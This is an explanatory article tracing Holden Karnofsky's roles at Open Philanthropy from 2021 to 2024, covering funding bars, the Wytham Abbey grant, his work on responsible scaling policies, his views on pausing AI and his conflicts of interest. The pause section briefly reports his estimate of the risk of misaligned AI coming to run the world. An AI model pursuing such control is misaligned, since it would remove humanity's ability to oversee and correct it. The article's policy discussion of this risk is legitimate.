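# Holden Karnofsky's changing roles at Open Philanthropy, 2021 to 2024

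## The 2021 split of Open Philanthropy between two chief executives

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. It is one of the largest funders of work on risks from artificial intelligence. Karnofsky ran it alone until June 2021, when Alexander Berger, another co-founder, became joint chief executive. Within three years Karnofsky had taken leave to work on AI safety standards, become Director of AI Strategy and left the organisation.

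The organisation began inside GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to recommend charities backed by solid evidence to donors of any size. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider any cause and any kind of recipient. It partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that it became a limited liability company because a private foundation would have had less freedom to spend staff time on investments and advocacy groups. The drawback was that contributions to its running costs were not tax-deductible.

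Open Philanthropy recommends grants but does not control the money. According to its *Governance* page, it employs the people who investigate grants, and other bodies pay out the money, most often Good Ventures, which has no employees of its own. Berger (2024) recalled in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that in the very early days the approval process was an email to Tuna.

The four central figures were Karnofsky, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz. In a comment under Karnofsky's *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), Moskovitz described the level of longtermist funding as "one of the few decisions the 4 of us" had always made jointly, which implies that they left most other decisions to one person or another.

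### Two portfolios and two funding bars

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Until 2023, it was also the name of one of Open Philanthropy's two portfolios, since renamed Global Catastrophic Risks. The portfolio covered risks from advanced AI and pandemics, as well as the growth of the community working on such risks. Much of that community was within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do as much good as possible. The other portfolio, Global Health and Wellbeing, included malaria nets, scientific research and the treatment of farmed chickens. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger defined Longtermism as work to raise the probability of a very long-lasting and positive future, and Global Health and Wellbeing as work to increase health or wellbeing worldwide.

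Each portfolio needed a funding bar, the lowest expected value for money at which Open Philanthropy would recommend a grant. On the health side, the bar was a multiple of the good done by giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year. Before 2019, it therefore used a "100x" bar, based on cash transfers to the world's poorest people. From 2019 it used roughly 1,000x, its estimate of the good that one more dollar to GiveWell's top charities could do.

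Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, explained how the bar for funding a grant would ideally be set. In principle, a funder would rank every grant available over the next 50 years, set aside money for each from the best down until it ran out, and use the value of the last grant as the bar. With less money, the list would end sooner and the bar would be higher. Because nobody can write the real list, they used a rough simulation, which suggested spending about 8–10% of remaining assets a year. In July 2022 their model put the bar at 1,100x to 1,200x. The bar later rose to about 2,000x, and Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a return to about 1,000x.

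Longtermist grants had no such number. Judging whether a grant to an AI safety laboratory clears 1,100x requires agreement on what a tiny change in the odds of human extinction is worth, and Open Philanthropy had long preferred to divide its capital between worldviews rather than make that comparison. Neither bar could therefore determine how much money each portfolio should have, so someone had to decide that separately.

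### The arrangement of June 2021

In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky described Berger's promotion as recognition of an existing division of work. Berger had for some time led most of the work aimed at verifiable results within the lifetimes of people alive today, while Karnofsky had focused increasingly on the long-run future. Both would now report directly to the board.

Karnofsky kept AI risk and biosecurity, including the choice of causes and background research in those areas, and efforts to draw more people into safeguarding the long-run future. Berger took global health and development (including funding for GiveWell's recommended charities), scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. He also kept the team that researched and picked new causes for that side. Late in 2021, Open Philanthropy turned the criminal justice reform programme into an independent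 organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million of seed funding.

Karnofsky described three differences between the portfolios. Berger's side put more weight on evidence, precedent and track record, whereas longtermist staff tended to work on problems where the record was thin, though he added that Berger's side also backed many long shots in policy and science. Berger's side could expect to recognise an effect within ten years or so, while it might take decades to learn whether some premises behind the longtermist grants were correct. Berger's side measured success by gains in health and wellbeing, and the longtermist side by how much a grant raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future.

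The difference in feedback probably matters most for oversight of the two chief executives. A board member could review Berger's results after a few years and question them. For Karnofsky's work, the board member could track intermediate progress but had to rely on judgement for much of the rest.

Berger's side had until then been called "near-termist". Karnofsky dropped the word because it gave the false impression that this side placed no value on future generations, and because the new name described the outcomes the grants were meant to produce.

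The announcement included no procedure for settling disagreements between the two chief executives, and it named nobody to handle matters that affected both halves of the organisation, such as its reputation. Presumably the board was responsible for these. The board formed in 2017 consisted of Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld, Karnofsky and Berger. If its membership was the same in 2021, the chief executives held two of the five seats on the board they reported to, and their main funders held two more.

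When Karnofsky announced a leave of absence in February 2023, he wrote that the four had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could run without him. He called Berger's promotion "a major step in this direction" that put Berger in charge of more than half of the employees and the giving. Berger had also served as sole chief executive during Karnofsky's parental leave in 2021. The original announcement of the promotion has nothing about succession. The two accounts are compatible, since dividing the role can also prepare for a succession, but outsiders who read only the first had little reason to expect Karnofsky to leave.

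Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. Of all funding through 2022, about 70% had gone to Global Health and Wellbeing and 30% to the longtermist portfolio.

That ratio is a poor guide to who was making the decisions, because much of Berger's share went to charities that GiveWell had picked. Open Philanthropy committed $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2021 and $350 million for 2022. Berger explained that the 30% longtermist share had mostly been limited by the number and size of good opportunities, and that this limit was loosening. The figure did not reflect a decision about how much longtermist work deserved. Grantmaking in the longtermist portfolio grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while its programme staff only doubled. In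 the autumn of 2022, as money was getting scarcer, Open Philanthropy decided to review the division.

### The pause of November 2022 and the new bar

Falling share prices in 2022, including Meta's, reduced Open Philanthropy's available assets by about 40% by July and by roughly half over the year. In July, Berger and Favaloro responded by setting the year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations at $350 million, down from the $500 million they had tentatively planned. Karnofsky's pause came in November.

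The delay has a decent explanation other than poor coordination. Grants to GiveWell's charities cluster near the bar, because another $10 million spent on bednets does almost as much good as the last $10 million. A small rise in the bar therefore rules out many of these grants. Berger later argued that longtermist grants vary more in value, with some far above the bar and others far below, so a fall in assets should affect the health side more.

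The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022 disrupted the longtermist side of Open Philanthropy. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of longtermist work through the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars, and its end cut the field's expected future funding by more than half. Many of its grantees now needed another funder. Karnofsky paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and community growth, with exceptions mainly for urgent grants that seemed highly likely to meet whatever funding standard was set next. The pause did not apply to Berger's portfolio.

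On 30 January 2023, Karnofsky reported in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that the pause had ended about a month earlier, and he described how the new bar was set. Each team leader ranked the grants their team had made over the previous 18 months. The exercise also included some grants by funders linked to FTX. Roughly, one grant ranked above another if you would choose it when you could make only one of the two. A large grant could be split into parts for ranking, since the first million dollars to a project may do far more good than the second. Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders, and the grants were then sorted into tiers, with tier 1 at the top.

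The ranking showed which grants any given total budget would have covered. Open Philanthropy used "a heavy dose of intuition" in deciding to fund everything at tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 on conditions, for example that a grant did not take long to investigate. By dollars, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking from those 18 months would have reached tier 4 or better, and about 70% tier 5 or better. Karnofsky offered 55% as a reasonable single estimate of what would pass. In Karnofsky's view, the other 45% would fall short because the standard had risen, not because they were bad grants. Total longtermist spending would stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost a funder.

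Haydn Belfield, commenting under the post, counted 142 longtermist grants on Open Philanthropy's public list since July 2021, worth about $235 million. Ten of them accounted for more than half of the money, and one, a $38.9 million grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, made up about a sixth. Because so few grants make up so much of the total, these percentages are little help to someone applying for $50,000.

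The budget itself rested on how fast the capital could run down. If capital earns a real return *r*, and a funder spends the same sum at the end of every year, the money lasts *n* years when that sum is

*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

of the starting capital. At a 5% return this gives about 8% for 20 years and about 5.5% for 50 years. Spending a bit under 5% never exhausts the capital. On each $1 billion, then, the choice is between roughly $80 million a year and $55 million a year. Karnofsky considered the difference "not huge", though it is nearly a third of the larger budget. The new bar left room for spending to double before it reached the 20-year pace. By the same arithmetic that means spending about 4% of capital, less than the assumed return, so the pot would grow until the spending did.

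Some readers thought this far too slow for people who expected powerful AI soon. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked why Open Philanthropy was not considering spending at least its AI money over five to ten years. Karnofsky replied that even someone whose median forecast for transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) was well under 20 years might want to hold money back. He said the strategic picture could be much clearer shortly before such AI arrived, and a 10–25% chance of a longer wait was some reason to save. He thought faster spending would make sense if the grants below the bar were good enough, but after looking over the ranking, he did not think they were.

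The capital available for longtermist grants depended on their share of Open Philanthropy's total funding. That share was subject to the wider review, which Karnofsky was not leading, so Karnofsky assumed 30–50% and described this as conservative. Raising the share from 30% to 50% increases the annual budget by two-thirds, while shortening the horizon from 50 years to 20 increases it by less than half. The share, which neither chief executive could set alone, therefore mattered more to the longtermist budget than the horizon did. Within the portfolio, however, Karnofsky could stop most new commitments and issue new guidance in about two months, and the published account mentions no role for Berger in this.

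The halves also differed in how much they told the public. Berger's side published its bar as a multiple. When Benjamin Todd asked whether the longtermist bar had doubled or tripled in expected value, Karnofsky had no good answer, and explained that his side ranked grants instead largely because such estimates were hard to produce. Investigators understood the bar through their knowledge of particular tier 4 grants, which is hard to convey to outsiders.

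A commenter, weeatquince, asked for the whole tier list, arguing that Open Philanthropy and GiveWell were specific in global health about the bar, who met it and who did not. The commenter said a longtermist list would show founders of new projects what to aim for, let other funders fill gaps and give critics something to check. Weeatquince added that uncertainty about the bar made people at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities, more hesitant to found organisations that would depend on longtermist money.

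Other readers raised concerns. Aleks_K expected people to treat a ranking of grants as a ranking of organisations, and pointed out that the public information on a grant is likely to be a small part of what decided its tier. Jason noted that staff had built the list quickly to find a cut-off, so readers should allow for an error of about one tier either way. Belfield estimated that Open Philanthropy would have to consult 100 to 120 grantees, which could harm its relations with them. A few grantees volunteered anyway, including Peter Wildeford for the research group Rethink Priorities. Jonas Vollmer offered to share the Atlas Fellowship's tier, but withdrew the offer after losing confidence that readers would interpret the numbers correctly.

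These are good reasons against publishing a ranking of grantees, but weaker reasons against telling each grantee its own tier privately, which several commenters also wanted. Some of the difference in openness was unavoidable, because Open Philanthropy could not publish multiples it had not calculated. But the ranking did exist, and under the 2021 arrangement no single executive was responsible for holding both portfolios to the same standard of disclosure.

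### Wytham Abbey

The new bar also affected a grant from the first months of the joint arrangement. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy committed money for Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house near Oxford, as a venue for conferences and workshops. According to Open Philanthropy, two grants to the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, provided £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) to buy, renovate and run the building. The grants were part of community growth, which was in Karnofsky's half of the organization.

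The case for buying the building was less odd than it later sounded. Events had helped to bring people into the field, and renting venues was expensive and laborious. Because the foundation could resell the building, staff put the real cost at a few million dollars. The proposal also arrived when FTX was making huge commitments, which, Berger wrote, made money look more abundant and lowered the bar for grants. At its final size, the grant would have ranked second among the ten largest that Belfield listed from the public record in January 2023. It does not appear there, so anyone trying to reconstruct the tiers from outside was missing one of the biggest grants.

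After the cost-effectiveness bar rose, the Abbey no longer met it. Open Philanthropy had agreed with Effective Ventures in advance that it would ask for a sale if the venue was not cost-effective enough, and it eventually did. Max Daniel, who did the evaluation for Open Philanthropy, said the recommendation to sell was based primarily on a cost-effectiveness analysis. Effective Ventures made the final decision.

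Berger did not think the grant was a mistake just because it fell below a later bar. In Berger's view, a funder that regrets none of its earlier grants after its expected resources halve had been spending too timidly. Berger did admit that not objecting as co-chief executive was a personal mistake. Berger had judged that the purchase posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy as an institution, and so "it wasn’t my place to try to stop it". The building then became a symbol of hypocrisy, the "effective altruist castle", and this harmed many people and organisations that had no part in the decision.

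Berger's reasoning amounts to an unwritten rule that each chief executive should stay out of the other's grants unless they endanger the whole organisation. The rule makes sense, because two chief executives who second-guess each other's grants have not divided the work. But it left out harm to third parties, which the longtermist staff who approved the grant had also neglected. They discussed how the purchase would reflect on Open Philanthropy as a funder, but gave much less thought to everyone else associated with effective altruism.

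How much the split was to blame for this is debatable. Berger was writing in March 2024, with the outcome known, and does not claim that an objection would have stopped the purchase. Karnofsky might well have approved it as sole chief executive, given how plentiful money seemed in 2021. It is safer to conclude that the arrangement discouraged one senior person outside the portfolio from weighing in. Berger also wanted a higher bar for spending that could look profligate and harm the communities around Open Philanthropy. By then he was sole chief executive and could apply that bar to both portfolios.

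## The 2023 leave of absence and the move to AI strategy

On 20 January 2023, ten days before he published the new longtermist bar, Karnofsky told Open Philanthropy's staff that he would take a leave of absence. He announced it publicly on 23 February. He planned to spend about three months, possibly more, exploring direct work on AI safety from 8 March, while Berger ran the organisation alone. In late May, Open Philanthropy (2023) still called him co-CEO in its newsletter and described the leave as three months long, but it lasted about four and a half months. On 27 July he gave up the co-CEO title and became Director of AI Strategy, a post that the February announcement had not mentioned.

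The urgent reason for the leave was that Karnofsky thought transformative AI could arrive within the decade. He did not put the chance above 50%, but called it "too likely for my comfort", and he suspected he could help more by working on the problem than by making grants. An older reason was that he preferred starting organisations to running them. At both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy he had aimed from the start to build something that could run without him, and he thought GiveWell had done well under Hassenfeld. When a reader asked whether he was switching from a marathon to a sprint, he also mentioned Open Philanthropy's stage of development, and said he did not expect to work longer hours.

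Karnofsky, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had been preparing for this step for over a year, so it did not begin as a reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Karnofsky also seems to have been glad to hand over the job. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that the top of the organisation chart was not his "happy place" (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

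### Influence as a funder and influence through direct work

A commenter called Cinera was "surprised and confused" by the announcement, having expected Karnofsky to do much more for AI safety as head of a large funder than through direct work. The worry was reasonable, because Karnofsky had a kind of power over the field that nobody working on AI safety standards had. Over the previous winter, he had stopped most new longtermist commitments and reset the standard for them in about two months.

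Moskovitz agreed that the job had a lot of leverage, but wrote that Karnofsky also knew a vast amount about the subject and could apply that knowledge more directly to solving problems, at a time when such people were in "shockingly short supply". Another commenter, catherio, questioned the comparison because "direct work" suggests writing code or research papers, whereas Karnofsky was proposing to coordinate companies and researchers, which is still a form of leadership. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thought it could even make sense for Karnofsky to learn machine learning and complete some research projects, as a foundation for building a team later.

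Jack Malde asked whether longtermist giving might fall with Berger in charge, since he understood Berger to prioritise global health. Moskovitz expected it to rise. He thought that, even without longtermist assumptions, Open Philanthropy was giving too little to work on existential risks (threats of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), because FTX's money was gone and he now expected powerful AI sooner. Open Philanthropy had also spent less than its full theoretical budget the year before.

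This matters for Cinera's objection because, if the money was going to be there anyway, the only loss from Karnofsky's departure would be the difference between his grant decisions and those of whoever replaced him. That difference could still be large, because longtermist grants depend heavily on judgement, but it is much smaller than the office's whole influence. The value of working on AI strategy instead was also uncertain, since in February 2023 nobody knew whether the main AI companies would agree to any standards. A leave of a few months was a fairly low-risk way to find out, because Karnofsky kept his title and could have come back.

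### The work on standards

Karnofsky joined work that others had begun. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, was already developing tests for dangerous AI capabilities and thinking about standards to go with them. The team became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023.

Karnofsky described his part to Wiblin and Harris as advising groups such as this one, studying standards in more mature industries, and finding out which arguments for AI standards appealed to people. A working system would need tests that reveal when an AI system is dangerous, rules that link the results to specific precautions, and enough public support to put pressure on companies. He thought the area had a lot of potential but little activity, and that his experience of starting vaguely defined projects would be useful. Standards also made sense whichever AI risk people worried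 about most, since they should all want companies to measure a risk before deploying a system that carries it.

Karnofsky expected companies to have various motives for restricting themselves voluntarily. Some would agree with the guidelines, and others would want good publicity, a defence against lawsuits or satisfied employees. A company might also hope that its competitors would accept the same limits, or expect regulation anyway and prefer rules based on a standard it could accept. Once made, a public commitment would be hard to break. Others could then tighten the standard over time, and governments could eventually turn it into law.

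In May 2023 Karnofsky put out a call for paid case studies of standards in other fields. He was most interested in high-stakes fields such as nuclear power, aviation and work with dangerous pathogens, and in voluntary standards that had shaped later regulation. He also wanted studies of failures, such as bond ratings, where agencies misjudged creditworthiness and led supposedly cautious institutions to take on too much risk. Each study was to explain who wrote the standard, how its audits worked and avoided being gamed, what compliance cost and what happened to companies that stopped complying. The pay was at least $75 an hour for up to 50 hours, or up to $3,750 a study at the minimum rate. Open Philanthropy provided the money on Karnofsky's recommendation.

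Karnofsky had already briefly studied farm animal welfare standards by talking to Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject. The first version of a standard seemed to matter disproportionately, because revisions tend to keep participation at about the same level. Even without formal audits, companies faced pressure to comply, because a whistleblower or undercover investigator might expose them and a false claim of compliance could amount to consumer or securities fraud. Bollard thought that activists, including some who protested and did not help write standards, had been important in getting companies to agree to treat animals better.

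Only some of this carries over to AI. It is fairly easy to see whether a hen is in a cage, but it can take a lot of knowledge and creativity to find out what an AI system can do. Karnofsky therefore pointed researchers towards finance, where risks are also hard to assess. A member of the European committee drafting standards for the EU's AI Act described another difference. A company can drop a voluntary commitment, but when experts there cannot agree on how to verify that a system is safe enough, the standard offers no way to comply, and the company must find another legal route or keep the system off the market.

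The call produced several dozen case studies. In 2024 Karnofsky published links to those whose authors had agreed, including studies of nuclear safety and the Basel III rules for banks. He had found them informative but had not yet written up his reflections as he had hoped, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced AI companies' policies.

### What the Director of AI Strategy did

In February Karnofsky had written that he would join or start another organisation if he went into AI safety full-time. He went full-time in July but stayed at Open Philanthropy. In a footnote to *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) explained that he had not reached the point of wanting to make such a move, and that Open Philanthropy was the best place for his AI safety work, at least for the time being. He was mostly advising on other people's projects, which did not require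 an organisation of his own, and founding one would have meant running an organisation again. This may help to explain why he stayed.

He would focus exclusively on AI in the new job, but he listed no duties and did not say whether he would still be involved in grants. An outsider could easily have read his new title as meaning that he set the strategy for Open Philanthropy's AI funding. Three months later, Greg Colbourn commented under Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) that Karnofsky had "a huge amount of clout" over where hundreds of millions of dollars for AI safety went.

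The clearest description of Karnofsky's role came only when he left Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, wrote that his work "no longer involves significant involvement in grantmaking" and that confusion about this was a significant problem. For over a year he had been helping design and promote a framework for catching early warning signs of dangerous AI. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, wrote that Karnofsky had helped run the organisation until July 2023.

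It is therefore fairly clear that Karnofsky did not oversee the AI grants as Director of AI Strategy. He may have been involved to a lesser extent, since the word "significant" does not rule this out and he had recommended payments for the case studies even while on leave. He also stayed on the board, and so kept a formal role in governing the organisation. Neither Karnofsky nor Berger gave a date on which Karnofsky stopped making decisions about longtermist grants.

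### Responsible scaling policies

By the autumn, Karnofsky was spending much of his time helping to get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies (RSPs). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September while the group was still part of ARC, set out the idea. In an RSP, a company states what level of AI capabilities its current safeguards can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or improving its systems without better safeguards. A good policy specifies which test results would signal danger, what protections are required, how testing will be done, how the company will respond if protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check that it follows the policy.

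One example was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The company would have to prevent anyone from getting this help from the model or stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If it could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep everyone from using the model, including its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as possible and stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security was good enough.

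METR also proposed an escape clause that would let a company continue scaling if it believed that other developers posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The science of testing for catastrophic risks was also very new, so the tests might miss early signs of danger or constantly raise false alarms.

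METR credited Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) described his part a little more broadly, saying he collaborated with METR to develop and pitch the idea. Anthropic, whose president is married to Karnofsky, was the first company to publish such a policy. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation.

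### "We're Not Ready"

While Karnofsky was promoting these policies, people kept asking whether he favoured a pause in AI development. In his answer, on 27 October 2023, he put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10%. If people developed it that soon on something like the current path, he thought the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) was between 10% and 90%. He thought adequate protection would require much better information security and breakthroughs in alignment research, and that even decades might not be enough.

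Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on work to make general AI more capable, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and research on better algorithms. Developers could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would stop again before going beyond that point. He found it plausible that the whole process, including a series of small steps and further pauses, should take decades or more.

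He had not held this view a few years earlier. But by 2023, researchers could learn a huge amount about alignment from the models they already had, and he could no longer rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a catastrophically dangerous one. Theft added to the risk, because people with stolen weights could keep improving a model with better fine-tuning and tools.

Karnofsky was much less sure about a partial pause. If a government bans large training runs while chip production and research on algorithms continue, developers could use all the accumulated progress at once when the ban ends. AI might then advance much faster than it would have without a ban. If enforcement is weak, the most cautious people may stop working on AI while the least cautious race ahead.

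Karnofsky would probably have welcomed a US law against training runs larger than the biggest at the time, if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put convincing limits on the risk. He would have considered a pause by executive order bad if it was patchily enforced and likely to be overturned when the other party took power. Neither measure restricted chips or algorithms. They differed in how long the pause would last, how well the government would enforce it and how serious a signal it would send to other countries. He had little confidence in either judgement.

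People could support an RSP without agreeing on how large or how near the danger was. Those who thought catastrophic risks were far-fetched could accept a rule that would take effect only when tests found dangerous capabilities, while those who expected such risks soon could support the same rule, expecting it to take effect soon. Karnofsky therefore hoped for wider agreement on a conditional pause than on an immediate one. People could still add stricter conditions later, and companies could find out what worked before governments wrote detailed rules.

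Geoffrey Miller replied that surveys showed considerable public support for a strictly enforced global pause, and that moral stigma could shut down AI development without formal regulation. Ryan Greenblatt thought the public might support a pause on scaling but doubted it would support one that included hardware. If such a pause lasted more than ten years, it would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia, destroy many jobs and hurt the stock market.

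Greenblatt's point counts against the pause Karnofsky preferred, and Miller's counts against the compromise. Greenblatt's point also supports Karnofsky's fear that campaigners would end up with a partial pause. Karnofsky thought a big coalition for a pause was out of reach, but he based this on his impression of what people believed about AI risk and cited no surveys.

### Self-regulation as a substitute for law

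When Karnofsky announced his leave, a commenter called Ofer also warned that AI companies could easily end up with self-regulation designed mainly to look helpful, so that governments would leave them alone. In October, Karnofsky acknowledged a version of this risk, that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient. He wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. He expected lawmakers to treat the industry's standards as a minimum if there was strong political support for strict rules, and thought that without such support, standards with conditional pauses would still be a major improvement on having none.

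This reply treats political support as fixed. Ofer's worry applies even if support starts out strong, because voluntary policies could weaken it by convincing lawmakers that companies are already handling the problem. To prevent this, Karnofsky proposed that supporters of RSPs say openly that the policies were not enough.

*Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) argues that the name "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) was misleading because it implied that companies already knew how to scale responsibly. In most dangerous industries, risk management begins with deciding how much risk is acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designs to keep core damage to a theoretical frequency of once in 10,000 years. RSPs had no equivalent figure, so a company could pass its own tests without showing that the remaining risk was tolerable.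 The essay proposes renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and stating in each one that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) agreed that voluntary action was not enough and thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He expected RSPs to make regulation easier by giving officials existing practices to build on and making the idea of serious precautions more legitimate. A specific commitment is also easier to criticise than a vague promise to be careful. He thought a very good RSP could reduce risk perhaps tenfold, but clarified in the discussion that this assumed international regulation as well.

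A commenter there traced much of the disagreement to different views of politics, specifically whether a weak policy may waste the only brief opportunity to pass a law or is a useful start that makes larger measures easier to pass.

### Company frameworks and state laws in 2026

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and described these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI rules. Both state laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

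Voluntary policies did not prevent all regulation, and they gave legislators something to copy. But Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or pauses under certain conditions. One commenter disagreed, pointing out that the EU's code of practice allows companies to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. That is a real condition, although companies judge the risks using much the same methods as in their own frameworks. It is hard to know whether legislators would have demanded more without the voluntary policies.

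Anthropic, the first company to make such commitments, has since loosened them. On 24 February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, though it kept the protections it already had. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the revision, argued that the old policy gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so serious. Tests had also turned out to be less decisive than he had hoped. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards in May 2025 because its argument for a low level of risk had become too weak to rely on. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence of a high one.

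Several commenters saw the change as a broken promise. Karnofsky replied that he had never counted on voluntary pauses and had presented RSPs in his 2023 essay as a way to build consensus for regulation. The essay and METR's escape clause both support this. Still, people had good reason to take the commitment literally. METR had listed readiness to pause among the key components of a good policy, and in April 2024 Karnofsky himself described the framework as a commitment to have sufficient protections in place or to pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency".

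The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's safety goals, and rules for publishing reports on its models' risks and having outsiders review those reports.

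## The 2024 departure and the conflict of interest

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy on 29 April 2024, nine months after becoming its Director of AI Strategy. He joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, as a visiting scholar at its California office. He and Berger each published an announcement that day. Only Karnofsky's gave reasons, including his marriage to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic.

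Berger wrote that Karnofsky had done far more than anyone else to establish Open Philanthropy's culture and views. Under Karnofsky, yearly grants had grown from single-digit millions of dollars to many hundreds of millions. He had also changed his mind about global catastrophic risks and led the organisation to give them much more weight. Berger did not mention the marriage or Karnofsky's seat on the board.

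Karnofsky wanted to clear up confusion about whether he still had a say in grants, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. He also wanted to move away from the "particular power dynamics" of philanthropy. He did not elaborate, but someone whose organisation depends on Open Philanthropy's money may hesitate to tell one of its founders that his ideas about AI standards are wrong.

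At Carnegie, Karnofsky planned to study which AI capabilities might increase the risk of a global catastrophe, how to spot early signs of them, and which protective measures, such as strong information security, matter for handling them safely. This continued his work on responsible scaling policies, but Carnegie gave him a new audience. Its network included many people who knew international affairs whom he would not otherwise have met. He also said that Carnegie's president, Tino Cuéllar, took the biggest AI risks seriously.

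Karnofsky stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, "at least for the time being", which fits poorly with his wish for less ambiguity. Directors don't usually pick grants, but they oversee the chief executive, so outsiders still had some reason to think Karnofsky could influence the funding.

### How the conflict arose

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy based its case for the grant more on this partnership than on how OpenAI would use the money.

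In its public write-up, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. It did not mention any recusal. It listed the existing "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would help communication. They probably did, but they also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI independently.

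Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married later in 2017, and he remained on OpenAI's board until 2021. Ofer, the commenter who had warned about self-regulation, pointed out in 2023 that both Amodei siblings had become vice presidents at OpenAI after Karnofsky joined the board. Ofer did not allege that Karnofsky had arranged this. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that the siblings were in the group that left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic. Daniela Amodei kept her equity in OpenAI and acquired equity in Anthropic, which gave Karnofsky a financial interest in two of the companies whose safety standards he later worked on.

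On 22 March 2023, two weeks into his leave of absence, Karnofsky wrote that his wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge was not legally binding. She had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He added that she might pledge more if there was a "tangible compelling reason to do so".

If she keeps the pledge, the couple will personally gain a fifth of what they otherwise would have from Anthropic's success. That is still a lot of money if the stake is large. People who care what their donations achieve also have a reason to want the other four-fifths to be worth more.

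### The 2017 change in disclosure

Ofer asked how Karnofsky would handle conflicts of interest and be open about them, given that Open Philanthropy had decided under his leadership to generally stop publishing "relationship disclosures".

This description of the decision is accurate. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* dates the change to August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, explaining that some had unnecessarily infringed on the privacy of staff and grantees and that its thinking about what to publish had changed. It kept a few, including the OpenAI disclosure, where people had already discussed the relationship publicly or where it was important to the basic case for a grant.

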